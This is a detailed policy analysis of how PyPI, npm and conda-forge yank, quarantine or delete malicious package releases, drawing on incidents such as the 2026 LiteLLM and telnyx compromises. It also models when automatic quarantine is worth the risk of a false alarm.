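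Publishing raw scanner alerts immediately would damage the reputations of innocent maintainers, because many of the alerts are wrong. It would also show attackers which of their tricks had failed. Companies pay for their scanning partly by selling early warnings, so some might scan less if they had to give the warnings away.

These objections apply more strongly to publishing every alert than to telling the registry privately. A reasonable rule would be that a company reports a release to PyPI as soon as it blocks it for its own customers, and that a public record follows once someone has confirmed that the release is malicious. PyPI would still have to treat a single report with caution. A company may block a release on weak evidence, because its customers can keep using the previous version.

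### How npm handles reports

npm also has a report button on each package's page. Its form asks for the reporter's name and e-mail address, a description with supporting evidence, and every affected version, according to npm. The question about versions makes the form better suited to compromised releases than PyPI's project-level report.

npm promises in its security policy to review security reports on the next business day. Its staff are generally offline on most US holidays, but off-hours support staff can fix many problems and alert a security contact.

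In July 2026, npm announced that it would scan new packages before anyone could install them. Depending on the result, it publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but doubts that it will catch enough, arguing that GitHub's existing technology leaves hundreds of malicious packages online each day. Holding a package has a clear advantage over PyPI's process, since nobody can install it while it waits for a reviewer, but it may also delay updates from honest maintainers.

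## Choosing between yanking, quarantine and deletion

Once a reviewer has confirmed that a release is malicious, PyPI offers three ways to stop installers from fetching it. A maintainer can yank the release, an administrator can quarantine the project, and either can permanently delete files. These actions protect different users, and some also block harmless installs.

### Yanking a release

*PEP 592* (Stufft, 2019) added yanking to Python's packaging standards to deal with broken releases. For example, a project might drop support for an old version of Python but forget to record this in the package's metadata, so installers using that version download a release that cannot run. Deleting the release would help those users, but it would break the builds of everyone who had pinned it without trouble. Yanking leaves the file in place but marks it so that installers skip it.

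Under the standard, an installer must ignore a yanked release if any other version satisfies the request. If none does, the installer may refuse to install anything, or it may follow one of two suggested policies. Under the first, it accepts a yanked file only if the user has pinned that exact version with `==` or `===`, without a wildcard such as `==1.9.*`. Under the second, it accepts a yanked file only if a lock file already names it. Under either policy, the installer should print a warning, which can include the maintainer's reason for the yank.

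The standard allows a registry to yank single files, but according to PyPI's *Yanking*, PyPI only supports yanking entire releases. Maintainers yank a release on the project's management page and can reverse the yank. PyPI suggests yanking a release that is broken, breaks its own compatibility promises or contains a security vulnerability, but does not list malware as a reason.

Stufft wanted a person who newly requests a yanked file to get an error, but a computer repeating an old instruction to still get the file. This makes sense for a broken release, because a build that has used the file for months presumably works despite the fault. The behaviour is wrong for a credential stealer, which would run again in every build.

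### Quarantining a project

PyPI's administrators can impose a quarantine, and PyPI's software can now do so automatically when trusted reporters agree, but only the administrators can lift it. The quarantine, which *PEP 792* (Woodruff and Tuesca, 2025) calls "a strengthened yank", covers the project and all its releases. Installers still find the project's name in the index but no files to download, so every new download fails.

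During a quarantine, PyPI accepts no uploads to the project and its owners can't change anything. While administrators deal with the malicious version, neither an attacker with a stolen token can publish another one nor the real maintainers a clean replacement. If the malware report turns out to be wrong, an administrator clears the project and all its files become available again.

### Deleting files

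A project's owners and administrators can delete a single file, a release or the whole project. PyPI describes removals as "pretty much irrevocable". Staff can reconstruct some of the database entries, but the work is slow and tricky, so they do it only in severe emergencies. PyPI also blocks the reuse of file names, so a maintainer who deletes a harmless release by mistake normally has to republish the code under a new version number. When administrators delete an entire malicious project, they often ban its name as well.

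### One malicious release and three users

In the invented package modelroute, again used as the example, version 1.9.1 is malicious, and 1.9.0 and all earlier versions are clean. Three users each install the package in a fresh environment.

| Request | No action | Yank 1.9.1 | Quarantine modelroute | Delete 1.9.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `modelroute` | Malware | 1.9.0 | Install fails | 1.9.0 |
| `modelroute==1.9.1` | Malware | Malware, with a warning | Install fails | Install fails |
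| `modelroute==1.9.0` | 1.9.0 | 1.9.0 | Install fails | 1.9.0 |

Yanking a malicious release doesn't protect users who have pinned that version, such as a team that updated its lock file during the attack. The hash check still passes, because the lock file contains the hash of the malicious file. The installer's warning that the release was yanked is also easy to miss in the log of an automated build.

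Quarantine protects the second user but blocks the third, who had pinned a clean version and was never at risk. Popular libraries have many such users. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, so an hour in quarantine blocks roughly 100,000 installs. If half of those pin a version, as PyPI's estimate suggests, quarantine blocks about 50,000 pinned installs an hour, most of them probably for clean releases.

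Deleting only version 1.9.1 gives all three users the right result, but someone must first identify the bad releases, which can take hours in a large library. Deletion alone does not stop an attacker who still has a working token from uploading 1.9.2. Deletion is also hard to reverse, and it takes the malware away from people who need to study it, for example to find which addresses it contacts. Woodruff and Challande (2024), in *PEP 763*, add that after a deletion, outside investigators struggle to tell an honest maintainer from an attacker covering their tracks.

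Hopper (2026), in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*, reports that PyPI keeps about 36 terabytes of files from deleted releases and abandoned uploads in cold storage, as much as it holds in live packages. PyPI staff may therefore still be able to examine a deleted file when outside researchers cannot.

Deletion may also fail to stop some installs. CERT.at (2026), Austria's national computer emergency team, deleted a project from PyPI's test site and found that anyone with the direct link could still download its files. The installer uv saves these links in its lock file and doesn't check the index again, so it installed the deleted package. CERT.at tried four package managers with lock files, and only uv did this. The "install fails" entry in the table's last column may therefore be wrong for uv users. Quarantine probably has the same gap, since it works by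 removing the links from the index.

It makes sense to quarantine a compromised project first and delete the malicious releases later. Quarantine is quick and reversible, and it freezes the project while administrators and maintainers work out which versions are malicious and replace any stolen credentials. They can then save a copy of the malicious files, delete those releases and lift the quarantine. PyPI followed much the same order with LiteLLM and telnyx in March 2026.

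A maintainer who finds the malware before PyPI does cannot impose a quarantine, but should revoke the stolen token, save the files and their hashes, delete the bad release and report it. Yanking the release is a reasonable first step while someone saves the files, but it should still be deleted afterwards.

### Why quarantine covers the whole project

Before August 2024, PyPI administrators' main tool against malware was removing the project completely. PyPI wanted a measure administrators could apply quickly and undo. Most malicious projects had only one release, so blocking the project usually had the same effect as blocking the release.

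PyPI considered quarantining individual releases. One design would have extended the yank mechanism by applying a stronger mark to every release of a project, which would have made it possible to quarantine a single release later. PyPI judged this too complex for what it called a "rare edge case", a mature project with one bad new release. It accepted that a quarantine might cut off users of older, clean releases, said it would track closely whether this happened, and postponed the work until it did.

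PyPI also dropped a plan to let approved researchers download quarantined files through a special interface, because the interface depended on an unfinished login system. Quarantine preserves the evidence but does not by itself give outsiders access to it.

The edge case has since become a familiar kind of attack, with telnyx, mistralai and LiteLLM (twice) compromised in 2026 alone. PyPI still does not appear to have added quarantine for single releases. The newest announcements on its blog in early December 2026 don't mention it, and in June a participant in the forum discussion *Pre-Pep* said automatic quarantine of individual files would be "a really useful feature for PyPI".

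PyPI could quarantine a single release without any change to installers. It would leave the release's files out of the index, which has the same effect on pip as deleting them, and restore them if the report proved wrong. The harder part is that PyPI would also have to block new uploads, or an attacker could publish the malware again under the next version number.

### Telling software that a project is in quarantine

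If a project has no files in the index, installation fails and the user cannot tell why, so they may suspect a spelling mistake or a network fault. Operators of private copies of PyPI have a bigger problem, because they have to decide what to do with files they already hold.

In *Detecting Quarantined Packages*, one such operator, jonyoder, had resorted to comparing two of PyPI's interfaces. For a quarantined project, one returned a page and the other returned "not found". Another forum member pointed out that PyPI's changelog feed, a running list of changes to the registry, already records quarantines.

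PEP 792 provides a more direct method by defining four statuses for a project: active, archived, quarantined and deprecated. A registry must not offer a quarantined project's files for download or accept new uploads to it. The registry can add a reason, and an installer can warn the user. PyPI has published the first three statuses in its index since August 2025, though at launch it did not give reasons. Tools can read the status from the index's HTML or JSON version, but PyPI has since frozen the HTML version, so new tools should use JSON.

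A project has one status, which applies to all its releases, so it cannot show that 1.9.1 is malicious and 1.9.0 is fine. The status also returns to "active" when the quarantine ends, so a tool that checks once a day could miss a quarantine of a few hours. Software still has to check an advisory database such as OSV to determine whether a particular version was malicious.

### Limiting what owners can delete

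Woodruff and Challande list several cases in which owners caused trouble on PyPI by deleting files or projects, without any attacker being involved. In 2022, the maintainer of atomicwrites deleted the project to get rid of its "critical" label, without realising that this would also delete all its releases. Projects that depended on it, including the widely used testing tool pytest, broke until administrators restored it. In 2024, PySimpleGUI changed its licence and deleted nearly all its earlier releases, although people were downloading the package about 25,000 times a day.

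PEP 763 would have let owners delete a file only within 72 hours of uploading it. After that, they could only have yanked the release. Pre-release versions would have been exempt, and administrators could still have deleted anything. The PEP rejected a rule protecting any release that other projects depend on, because some packages' dependencies are determined by code that runs during the build, so PyPI can't reliably identify them. It also rejected a limit based on downloads, since a specialised package can be critical to a few users.

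Supporters of the proposal to block deletions more than 72 hours after upload argued that it would make it harder for attackers to delete their malware and hide what they had done. The benefit would have been small for compromised releases of popular projects. The March attack on LiteLLM lasted less than three hours, and an attacker could have deleted the files that evening, well within the limit. Because recent uploads could still be deleted, the proposal would also seldom have hindered an honest maintainer removing a new malicious release.

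Woodruff and Challande withdrew the proposal in September 2025, after participants in the discussion concluded that Python's standards process was not necessarily the right place to set PyPI's policies. The withdrawal was not a judgment on the idea itself. PyPI's rules did not change, and PyPI remains unusual in letting owners delete so freely. Nine of the 13 package registries that Woodruff and Challande compared restricted deletion by users or did not allow it.

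### No new files after 14 days

Until July 2026, an owner could add files to a PyPI release of any age. A malicious wheel added to modelroute 1.9.0 could have reached even the third user in the example, unless hashes in a lock file blocked it. The release would then have contained both clean and malicious files, and yanking the entire release is a poor remedy for that. PyPI knows of no attack that used this method, but since 8 July 2026 it has rejected new files for releases older than 14 days.

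Developers had discussed a limit on late uploads to existing releases since January 2024. The proposal stalled because some projects used late uploads to support new versions of Python, but the attacks on LiteLLM and telnyx revived it. PyPI's staff searched the database for releases created since the start of 2025 to see how many projects a limit would affect. The thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* gives the results.

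| Time between release and a later file | Projects that added one |
|---|---|
| At least 1 day | 2,478 |
| At least 2 days | 2,188 |
| At least 3 days | 2,008 |
| At least 7 days | 1,611 |
| At least 14 days | 1,295 |

With a 14-day limit on adding files to a release, two or three projects a day would run into the limit until maintainers got used to publishing a new version instead. A three-day limit would have affected 55% more projects. Among the 15,000 most popular projects, PyPI found only 56 that had added a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. At a packaging meeting in spring 2026, participants broadly agreed that those projects could publish a new version.

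The rule may affect machine-learning projects more than most, because they often build separate wheels for many systems. One example in the thread is tensorflow-metal, which lets the TensorFlow library use Apple's graphics processors. It received a file 45 days after release. Other examples include builds of the image-processing libraries dlib and OpenCV.

An attacker can still add files to a release during its first 14 days. PyPI also warns users not to rely on the 14-day rule yet, because no interface shows whether a release is closed to new files.

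### Staged uploads

On PyPI, each file becomes public as soon as its upload finishes. A release with ten wheels therefore appears one file at a time, and users may download the first wheels before a scanner has seen the rest. *PEP 694* (Warsaw, Stufft and Durbin, 2022) proposes that a maintainer open a session, upload all the files to a private stage, test them through a secret link and then publish them together. The proposal was still a draft after its latest revision in July 2026.

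Staging could reduce the need for yanks and quarantines. After a maintainer asks to publish, the registry may hold the release while it validates the files, and it could use that time to scan for malware. PyPI would also check the uploader's permission at every step, so if a project's owners revoked a stolen account's access while a malicious release was still staged, the attacker could no longer publish it.

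An attacker would have no reason to leave a release staged, and the proposed upload system does not require a malware scan. The proposal also sets no end date for the existing upload method, so an attacker could use that instead unless PyPI applied the same checks to both. Upload sessions could also add files to a version that is already public, so PyPI would have to enforce its 14-day limit there too. PyPI hopes to use the new system to formally define "open" and "closed" releases.

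### How npm and conda-forge differ

npm restricts deletion by owners much as PEP 763 proposed. Denbraver (2025), in *Package Deletion Policies*, traces its policy to 2016, when a maintainer deleted left-pad, a package of about a dozen lines, and broke builds at thousands of projects. Under the current rules of npm, owners can remove a new package within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it. Later, it must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Nobody can undo the removal or use that version number again.

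Owners of other packages can only deprecate a version, which warns people who download it. This is even weaker against malware than a yank. The maintainer of a popular compromised package therefore usually needs help from npm's staff, who are not bound by these limits. After confirming a report, npm replaces the package with a security placeholder and publishes an advisory. If only one version of a useful package is malicious, staff can remove that version and leave the others.

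npm's scan of new releases adds a complication. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) puts the usual delay before a release becomes available at about five minutes, and sometimes 15 or more. Owners cannot deprecate or remove the release during that time. A maintainer who spots a malicious upload within a minute must wait for the scan to finish, and if the scan misses the malware, the release becomes public before the maintainer can remove it.

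conda-forge, a community collection of packages for the conda installer, is popular in scientific computing and machine learning. According to conda-forge's *Maintaining packages*, it does not allow anyone to edit or delete a published package, so that people can recreate old environments exactly. A maintainer who wants to withdraw one submits a list of its files, and once someone approves the request, a bot labels them "broken". Since conda-forge's *New Process for Marking Packages as Broken* (2020), these files have stayed on the main channel but disappeared from its index.

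Once conda-forge marks a file as broken, ordinary installs can't find it, even if the user names its version. But conda-forge's *Removing broken packages* notes that people can still get the file through a link in a lock file, by downloading it manually or by asking for the "broken" label.

| Action | Who can take it | What it covers | A user who pins the bad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI yank | Maintainers | One release | Gets it, with a warning |
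| PyPI quarantine | Administrators or an automatic rule | The whole project | Install fails |
| PyPI deletion | Owners or administrators | A file, release or project | Install fails |
| npm deprecation | Maintainers | A version or package | Gets it, with a warning |
| npm removal | Owners within limits, or staff | A version or package | Install fails |
| conda-forge "broken" label | A bot, after approval | Individual files | Install fails, unless a lock file has the link |

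conda-forge's policy suits broken packages better than malware. For a credential stealer, a file that stays downloadable through old lock files is a continuing danger, and the gain in reproducibility is worth little. Denbraver recommends that every registry let its administrators delete malicious packages, even if this causes problems for users.

### Copies that the registry cannot remove

A registry can act only on its own files, not on the copies held by mirrors. Other organisations run these mirrors, often to give users in one region faster downloads. According to an older npm post, *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, npm had several thousand mirrors, and each new package reached them within two or three seconds, which is too fast for any takedown to prevent.

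Some mirrors also keep malware long after the registry has removed it. Guo and colleagues checked six Chinese mirrors of PyPI and reported more than 4,500 malicious packages, which people had downloaded over 200,000 times.

| Mirror | Malicious packages | Malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 1,225 | 1,650 |
| Douban | 1,219 | 1,649 |
| Tsinghua University | 1,039 | 2,010 |
| BFSU (a Beijing university) | 1,034 | 2,005 |
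| Huawei | 2 | 5 |
| Aliyun | 1 | 3 |

The total is the sum of the second column, so it counts a package once for every mirror that holds it. The near-identical figures for Tencent and Douban, and for the two universities, suggest that these mirrors hold many of the same packages. The number of different packages could be as low as 1,225. The results for Huawei and Aliyun show that a large mirror can avoid the problem. Tsinghua and Tencent removed the packages after the researchers told them.

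A mirror that only adds files will accumulate malware, so its operator has to follow PyPI's changelog feed and act on removals and quarantines as well as new releases. PyPA's *File Yanking*, the current version of the standard, lets mirrors either leave out yanked files or copy them together with the yanked mark. Mirrors must not copy the files without the mark, because installers would then treat them as ordinary releases.

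Company caches need more judgement, because a company keeps its own copies of packages partly so that its builds survive when an owner deletes something, as PySimpleGUI's did. Dropping every file that disappears from PyPI would remove this protection, but keeping them all would mean serving malware. The operator should therefore block a project's files as soon as PyPI quarantines it, then check the advisory databases to see which versions were malicious. It can keep those blocked and release the rest, which gives the company the release-level quarantine that PyPI lacks. The operator can reasonably keep serving certain versions throughout the quarantine if it knows they entered the cache long before the attack and their hashes have not changed. It can also use the download log to find which machines fetched the bad version.

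Malware can also spread from PyPI to other registries. A conda-forge bot looks for new versions on PyPI and elsewhere and proposes matching updates to conda-forge packages. A maintainer has to accept each update, but if one accepts an update to a malicious release, removing that release from PyPI won't remove the conda package built from it.

Removing a release from registries and caches does not remove it from container images or from machines where it is already installed. A team has to find every image built during the attack, delete it and build a new one, since restarting a container from the old image brings the malware back. On an ordinary machine, running the install command again may change nothing, since pip keeps an installed version that satisfies the request. Even an upgrade may leave the malware in place, because the malicious 1.9.1 is higher than the newest version left on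 PyPI. Maintainers can publish a clean 1.9.2 as soon as PyPI lifts the quarantine, so that upgrades replace the bad files. Upgrading does not revoke stolen credentials or remove other files the malware has left behind.

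## Deciding when to quarantine automatically

PyPI's administrators can quarantine a project quickly and reverse the decision easily, but there are few of them and they are not always at work. PyPI's software can therefore quarantine a project on its own when trusted people report it. The hard part is deciding how much evidence to require. A mistaken report can break thousands of builds if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, people keep installing malware until another report arrives.

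### What is known of PyPI's rule

PyPI first described the idea in its 2024 post on quarantine. A project would enter quarantine automatically after "enough credible reports", and PyPI was still working out what "enough" and "credible" should mean. It floated two combinations that would be sufficient:

- at least two reports from trusted reporters
- one report from a trusted reporter and one from an ordinary user

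Anyone with a PyPI account counts as an ordinary user. The rule would count only one ordinary report per project, so nobody could take down a project by opening a dozen accounts. But thirteen users reported LiteLLM during the March 2026 attack, and under this rule their reports could not have triggered a quarantine unless a trusted reporter had joined them.

PyPI has not published the rule it uses now. Its 2026 incident report says only that trusted reporters "add weight to any given report" and that a later post will describe the system. That post was not among the newest on PyPI's blog in early December 2026. Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety and security engineer, said in Talk Python's *Security of everything at PyCon 2026* that PyPI lets reporters with almost no false alarms quarantine a project until an administrator clears or removes it. He didn't mention a second reporter, so one report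 from such a person may now be enough, but he may have been simplifying.

PyPI reported that its software automatically quarantined a project in March 2026, but Hopper wrote in May that automatic quarantine was still in development and would not arrive that year. Larson's (2026) slides from the same spring, *Alpha-Omega × Python Software Foundation*, list automatic quarantine among the next steps, so PyPI is probably still extending it.

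According to PyPI's *Common questions*, administrators can now quarantine a single release and leave the project's other releases installable, which is more precise than PyPI's blog suggests. PyPI had postponed this feature in 2024. It has not said whether the automatic rule quarantines one release or the whole project.

### Why PyPI relies on reporters and not on a scanner's score

A reporter's history is easier to interpret than a scanner's score. If administrators have confirmed 198 of someone's 200 reports, the next one has roughly a 99% chance of being right, as long as it concerns a similar kind of package. A scanner's score of 9 out of 10 does not mean a 90% chance that the package is malicious, and the same score may mean different things for a new project and a large library.

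Fiedler calls this a low false-positive rate. PyPI can only measure precision, though, because it sees the releases that a reporter flags but not the harmless ones that the reporter's scanner passed.

Many of these reports come from scanners. Fiedler singled out Kamil Mankowski, a volunteer in Austria whose software scans new uploads and often reports malware within 30 minutes of publication. By Fiedler's account, it has raised no false alarms so far. PyPI's administrators in effect trust this scanner because they have checked its results over a long period, which they have not done for scores from an unfamiliar tool.

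This arrangement costs PyPI little, because PyPI has no commercial relationship with any scanning company. But it also makes PyPI dependent on people who have no obligation to it. A volunteer can go on holiday, lose interest or take a job with a company that shares its findings only with customers.

Researchers who want to report through PyPI's API apply with an online form. PyPI said in 2024 that it would give them access within a few days to a private repository with instructions. It hasn't published what track record a reporter needs before its software will act on their reports, or what would make PyPI stop trusting a reporter.

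### The first 140 quarantines

From August through the end of 2024, PyPI's administrators quarantined about 140 projects and later removed all but one. The remaining project contained deliberately obscured code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and administrators lifted its quarantine after the owner fixed the problem. PyPI also wrote to the owners of more than 20 projects about the same kind of violation.

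One release from quarantine out of 140 suggests an error rate of about 0.7%, although with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 4%. But administrators chose each of these projects by hand after reading a report, so the figure measures how often they changed their minds. An automatic rule would act before anyone had looked, so its error rate could differ.

The record is even less informative about established projects. Most malware reports concern new projects with one release and hardly any users, and if PyPI quarantines one of those by mistake, almost nobody notices. PyPI did not say how many of the 140 were established. If five were, and administrators were right about all five, the true error rate for established projects could still be as high as 45%.

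Even a small project can be hard to judge. The owner of *py-inference-api*, a quarantined PyPI project, describes it as a defensive registration, made so that a company's staff would not install an impostor by accident. Companies do register names for this reason, but an attacker could write the same description. The package also runs code during installation to display a reminder, which makes it resemble one of the most common kinds of malware. PyPI's page doesn't give the reason for the quarantine. It is sensible to quarantine a project like this while somebody writes to the owner, because few people need the package in the meantime.

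### Telnyx, March 2026

On Friday 27 March 2026, three days after the first attack on LiteLLM, the same attackers published two malicious versions of telnyx, 4.87.1 and 4.87.2. The package lets Python programs use the services of Telnyx, a cloud communications company. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* concludes that the attackers probably used stolen credentials. Code they added to one of the library's own files downloaded an audio file and extracted a hidden program from it. The malware collected data on Linux, encrypted it and sent it to the attackers' server, while on Windows it installed a backdoor.

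PyPI's software quarantined the project without waiting for an administrator. PyPI gives these times:

| Interval | Duration |
|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| First report to quarantine | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Upload to quarantine | 3 hours 42 minutes |

Telnyx later switched to trusted publishing.

PyPI automatically quarantined telnyx 117 minutes after the first report, while its administrators took 72 minutes to quarantine LiteLLM by hand. Software can respond to a report in seconds, so the reports on telnyx had presumably not reached the threshold for most of the 117 minutes. PyPI has not said who sent the first report on telnyx or when the others arrived. If the rule resembled the one suggested in 2024, either an ordinary user reported telnyx first and no trusted reporter followed for nearly two hours, or one trusted reporter had to wait for somebody else to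 agree.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the first report came from an ordinary user, PyPI was right not to act on it automatically, and it needed an administrator or more trusted reporters. If the report came from a trusted reporter, the threshold was too high, and acting on that report would have cut the exposure window from 222 minutes to 105.

A lower threshold could not have helped during the first 105 minutes because PyPI had not yet received any reports. If a trusted reporter had flagged telnyx within 30 minutes, as Mankowski often does, and PyPI had acted on that report alone, the exposure window would have been 86% shorter.

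### Comparing the costs of waiting and of blocking

How sure should PyPI be before it blocks a project? Suppose someone has just reported the newest release of a popular library. PyPI can quarantine the project now or leave it available until an administrator has looked. Let p be the probability that the release is malicious. Leaving it available does harm if it is malicious, and blocking it does harm if it is not. PyPI should quarantine if

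p × b × h > (1 − p) × k × c

Here b is the number of installs per minute that fetch the suspect release, and h is the average harm from one of them if the release is malicious. On the other side, k is the number of installs per minute that a quarantine would block, and c is the average cost of a blocked install. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > kc / (kc + bh)

The March attack on LiteLLM provides realistic install rates. Users downloaded the malicious versions about 780 times a minute, and the library normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, all of which a project-wide quarantine would block. The harm ratio, h divided by c, is a guess. If a blocked install wastes ten minutes of somebody's time, a ratio of 100 means that a malicious install costs about 17 hours of work, which is plausible for a team that has to replace all its credentials and rebuild its machines. The threshold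 is then

1,700 / (1,700 + 780 × 100) = 2.1%

With these numbers, PyPI should quarantine the library even if the report has a 97% chance of being wrong. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Starting example | 2.1% |
| Harm is 10 times the cost of a block | 18% |
| Harm is 1,000 times the cost of a block | 0.2% |
| Only 170 installs a minute fetch the suspect release | 9% |
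| Every install fetches the suspect release, as with a new project | 1% |
| Both install rates are ten times lower | 2.1% |
| A mistaken block lasts six times as long as the malware would have stayed up | 12% |
| PyPI blocks only the suspect release, and 50 installs a minute fail | 0.06% |

A project's popularity changes how much is at stake but not the threshold, because it multiplies both sides equally. If a report has an even chance of being right, waiting 117 minutes would lead to about 46,000 malicious installs on average for a library like LiteLLM, and about 4,600 for one a tenth as popular.

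A wrongful quarantine takes up administrators' time and embarrasses the maintainers, however few people use the project. Popularity matters more once the formula includes this fixed harm. Suppose it is as bad as 1,000 blocked installs, and the review takes an hour. The threshold then rises from 2.1% to only 2.2% for LiteLLM, but to 91% for a project with one install an hour. PyPI should therefore require less evidence to quarantine a popular project than an obscure one.

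Review time also cancels out if a mistaken quarantine would last exactly as long as the malware would otherwise have stayed available. In practice the two can differ, because administrators may hurry to deal with live malware but leave a quarantined project until Monday if the danger seems to be over. A registry that quarantines automatically should therefore alert an administrator each time, so that mistaken quarantines are lifted quickly. PyPI planned such alerts in 2024, probably in its staff's chat channel.

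The largest change in the table comes from blocking one release instead of the whole project. Most people who would have fetched the suspect version then get the previous one, and only those who pinned the new version see an error. If PyPI's automatic rule can block a single release, it can act on much weaker evidence than it would need to block the whole project. But the attackers published two malicious versions of telnyx, so PyPI would also have to refuse new uploads until someone had reviewed the project.

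### How much one report proves

Malicious releases of established projects are so rare that even a good reporter's alert may fall short of the 2.1% threshold. Suppose that one in 100,000 new releases of such projects is malicious, and that a reporter catches 95% of these but wrongly reports one harmless release in 1,000. Out of 10 million releases, the reporter would make 95 correct reports and about 10,000 wrong ones, so the probability that any one report is right is slightly under 1%.

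Suppose that PyPI waits for a second reporter who is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. The two would agree on about 90 malicious releases and 10 harmless ones, which raises the probability that a release they both report is malicious to 90%. This is a good argument for requiring two reports, but the second report adds much less if the reporters' mistakes are related. They may well be, for example if both reporters use the same open-source rules or one has read the other's post.

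One report can be enough if the reporter is more careful. In this example, reports from someone who wrongly reports only one harmless release in 100,000 are right about 49% of the time, far above the threshold. By Fiedler's account, PyPI's best reporters may be at least this accurate. But their records come mainly from reporting new malicious projects, so PyPI should check how often they have been right about established ones before relying on a single report.

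The other combination that PyPI suggested is one trusted report and one ordinary report. An ordinary report is useful evidence if it explains exactly what the malicious code does, but the rule would count an empty one equally. Someone who steals a trusted reporter's credentials could also open a new account and file the second report, so the rule is hardly stronger against this kind of abuse than acting on one trusted report.

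PyPI could get most of the benefit of both approaches with a temporary block. After one trusted report, it would block the new release and any further uploads for, say, two hours and alert an administrator. A second report would extend the block. If nobody confirmed the first report before the block expired, PyPI would make the release available again.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

Taken literally, the formula would justify too many quarantines. A scanner with a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of about 5% on PyPI, which is above the 2.1% threshold. If PyPI quarantined every upload the scanner flagged, it would block about 107 harmless files a day. Maintainers would soon lose confidence in the registry, and users would learn to bypass it, even though each block might seem worthwhile on its own. Repeated false alarms make the next one more harmful, but the formula treats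 them as independent.

It also assumes that nobody is trying to exploit the rule. Someone could report a rival's project to take it offline on the day of an important release. PyPI said it required trusted reporters and capped ordinary reports to prevent abuse. Most trusted reporters have a reputation to protect, but some work for companies that have their own products. PyPI should therefore record who triggered each quarantine and review any reporter whose reports turn out to be wrong.

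Quarantine can also do more harm when the suspect release repairs a serious security flaw, because every blocked install leaves a machine vulnerable. The harm from a block may be ten times greater, which alone would raise the threshold from 2.1% to 18%. An attacker who is already exploiting the flaw would have a reason to report the fix as malware.

The formula leaves out the disruption a project-wide quarantine causes by blocking harmless versions when the report is correct, but including it raises the threshold only from 2.1% to 2.2%. The install counts are a bigger source of error. Many downloads go to mirrors, scanners and repeated automated builds, so 780 downloads a minute produce fewer than 780 new victims. If only one download in ten reached a machine with something to steal, the average harm would be ten times lower and the threshold would be 18%.

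### Wrongful takedowns

In the best-documented recent mistake, npm removed stylus, a widely used tool for writing website style sheets, on 23 July 2025 and published a malware advisory for it. Stylus had never contained malicious code. According to Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage*, the account of one of stylus's maintainers had published a different package that was malicious. npm banned the account and labelled all the packages associated with it malicious. Checkmarx could not establish whether a person or a program made that decision.

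npm replaced stylus with an empty placeholder, and builds that needed the real package began to fail. The outage lasted about 12 hours. Organisations that kept their own copies of npm packages recovered sooner or had no outage at all. The confusion also gave attackers a chance to offer malicious "workarounds" to developers who were desperate for a fix, although Checkmarx found no confirmed case of this.

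npm had made a similar mistake years earlier, while fighting spam. Its systems examined packages as people published them and flagged suspicious accounts in a chat channel for support staff to review. In its incident report, npm explains that the systems wrongly flagged a user named floatdrop and that staff then removed the account by mistake. They used an internal tool that deleted a user and all the user's packages in one action. Staff had carried out such removals thousands of times in the preceding months.

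In both cases, suspicion of an account led npm to remove packages that nobody had shown to be malicious. A registry can avoid this by blocking a suspicious account from publishing anything new, but removing an existing release only if there is evidence against that release. The floatdrop case is also a reason not to rely too much on human review. A person did review the flag, but someone who has approved thousands of correct removals may not check the next one carefully.

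PyPI has a safeguard that npm lacked. Its automatic rule can quarantine a project but not delete it, so a mistake is easy to undo.

### How owners appeal

The owner of a quarantined project or release can write to PyPI's security address and explain why the decision was wrong. PyPI does not promise a response time and has not published how long appeals take.

The maintainers of stylus got their package restored after asking for help on social media and working with npm and its owner, GitHub, to show that it was clean. The owner of a less popular package probably can't attract as much attention, so a registry should put appeals in a separate queue with a deadline. Owners can speed up the review by stating whether they published the release themselves, which commit it came from and what the suspicious code is for. But an attacker may control the owner's account, so an administrator also has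 to check the files and, if possible, contact another maintainer.

PyPI could tell owners why their project was quarantined and which lines of code led to it. It might withhold reporters' names to protect them. It could also publish the number of automatic quarantines, how many of them administrators reversed, and how long the mistaken ones lasted, with established projects counted separately. These figures would replace most of the guesses in the cost calculation.

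### Scanning every upload before publication

A registry could avoid much of this problem by holding each new release until a scanner has checked it. Nobody depends on a release that is not yet public, so a false alarm only delays an update, and users keep the previous version. The registry could therefore act on much weaker evidence than it needs for a quarantine.

npm now does this, usually with a delay of about five minutes. Seth Larson told Talk Python that PyPI can't review files before it publishes them because "there's too much volume".

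Computing costs alone do not seem to be the obstacle. At PyGuard's price of 2.3 cents per package, checking all of PyPI's new files would cost about $250 a day, or $90,000 a year. Handling the scanner's mistakes is harder. A reviewer who spent a minute on each false alarm could clear 107 a day in under two hours. But the alarms would arrive at all hours, and a maintainer who published an urgent fix on a Saturday night might have to wait for a review.

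Python developers debated the idea in 2026 in the forum thread *Pre-Pep*. Supporters argued that nobody has to fall victim before an attack can be detected. In the Miasma campaign, for example, attackers added start-up files to libraries that had never contained any, which a simple comparison with the previous version would have caught. Another participant argued that the registry should provide the protection, because beginners will not know to configure a waiting period themselves.

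The main objection was that a delay on the registry would hold up security fixes. Users who need an update at once can switch off a waiting period in their own installer, but not one on the registry. Supporters therefore proposed a short, fixed limit, and five minutes came up several times. Participants also asked which scanners PyPI would use and how good they were.

Under the draft proposal, a release would pass if the scanner had not returned a result within the time limit. *Pre-Pep* explains that a broken scanner should not block publishing forever. However, an attacker could exploit this rule by making a package so large or complicated that the scan never finishes in time. Thorough scanners are slow even on ordinary packages. CHASE took a median of 273 seconds, so a five-minute limit would probably cut off many of its scans. It would be safer to let a timed-out release pass automatically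 only if a fast comparison with the previous version has found nothing unusual, and to keep holding the rest.

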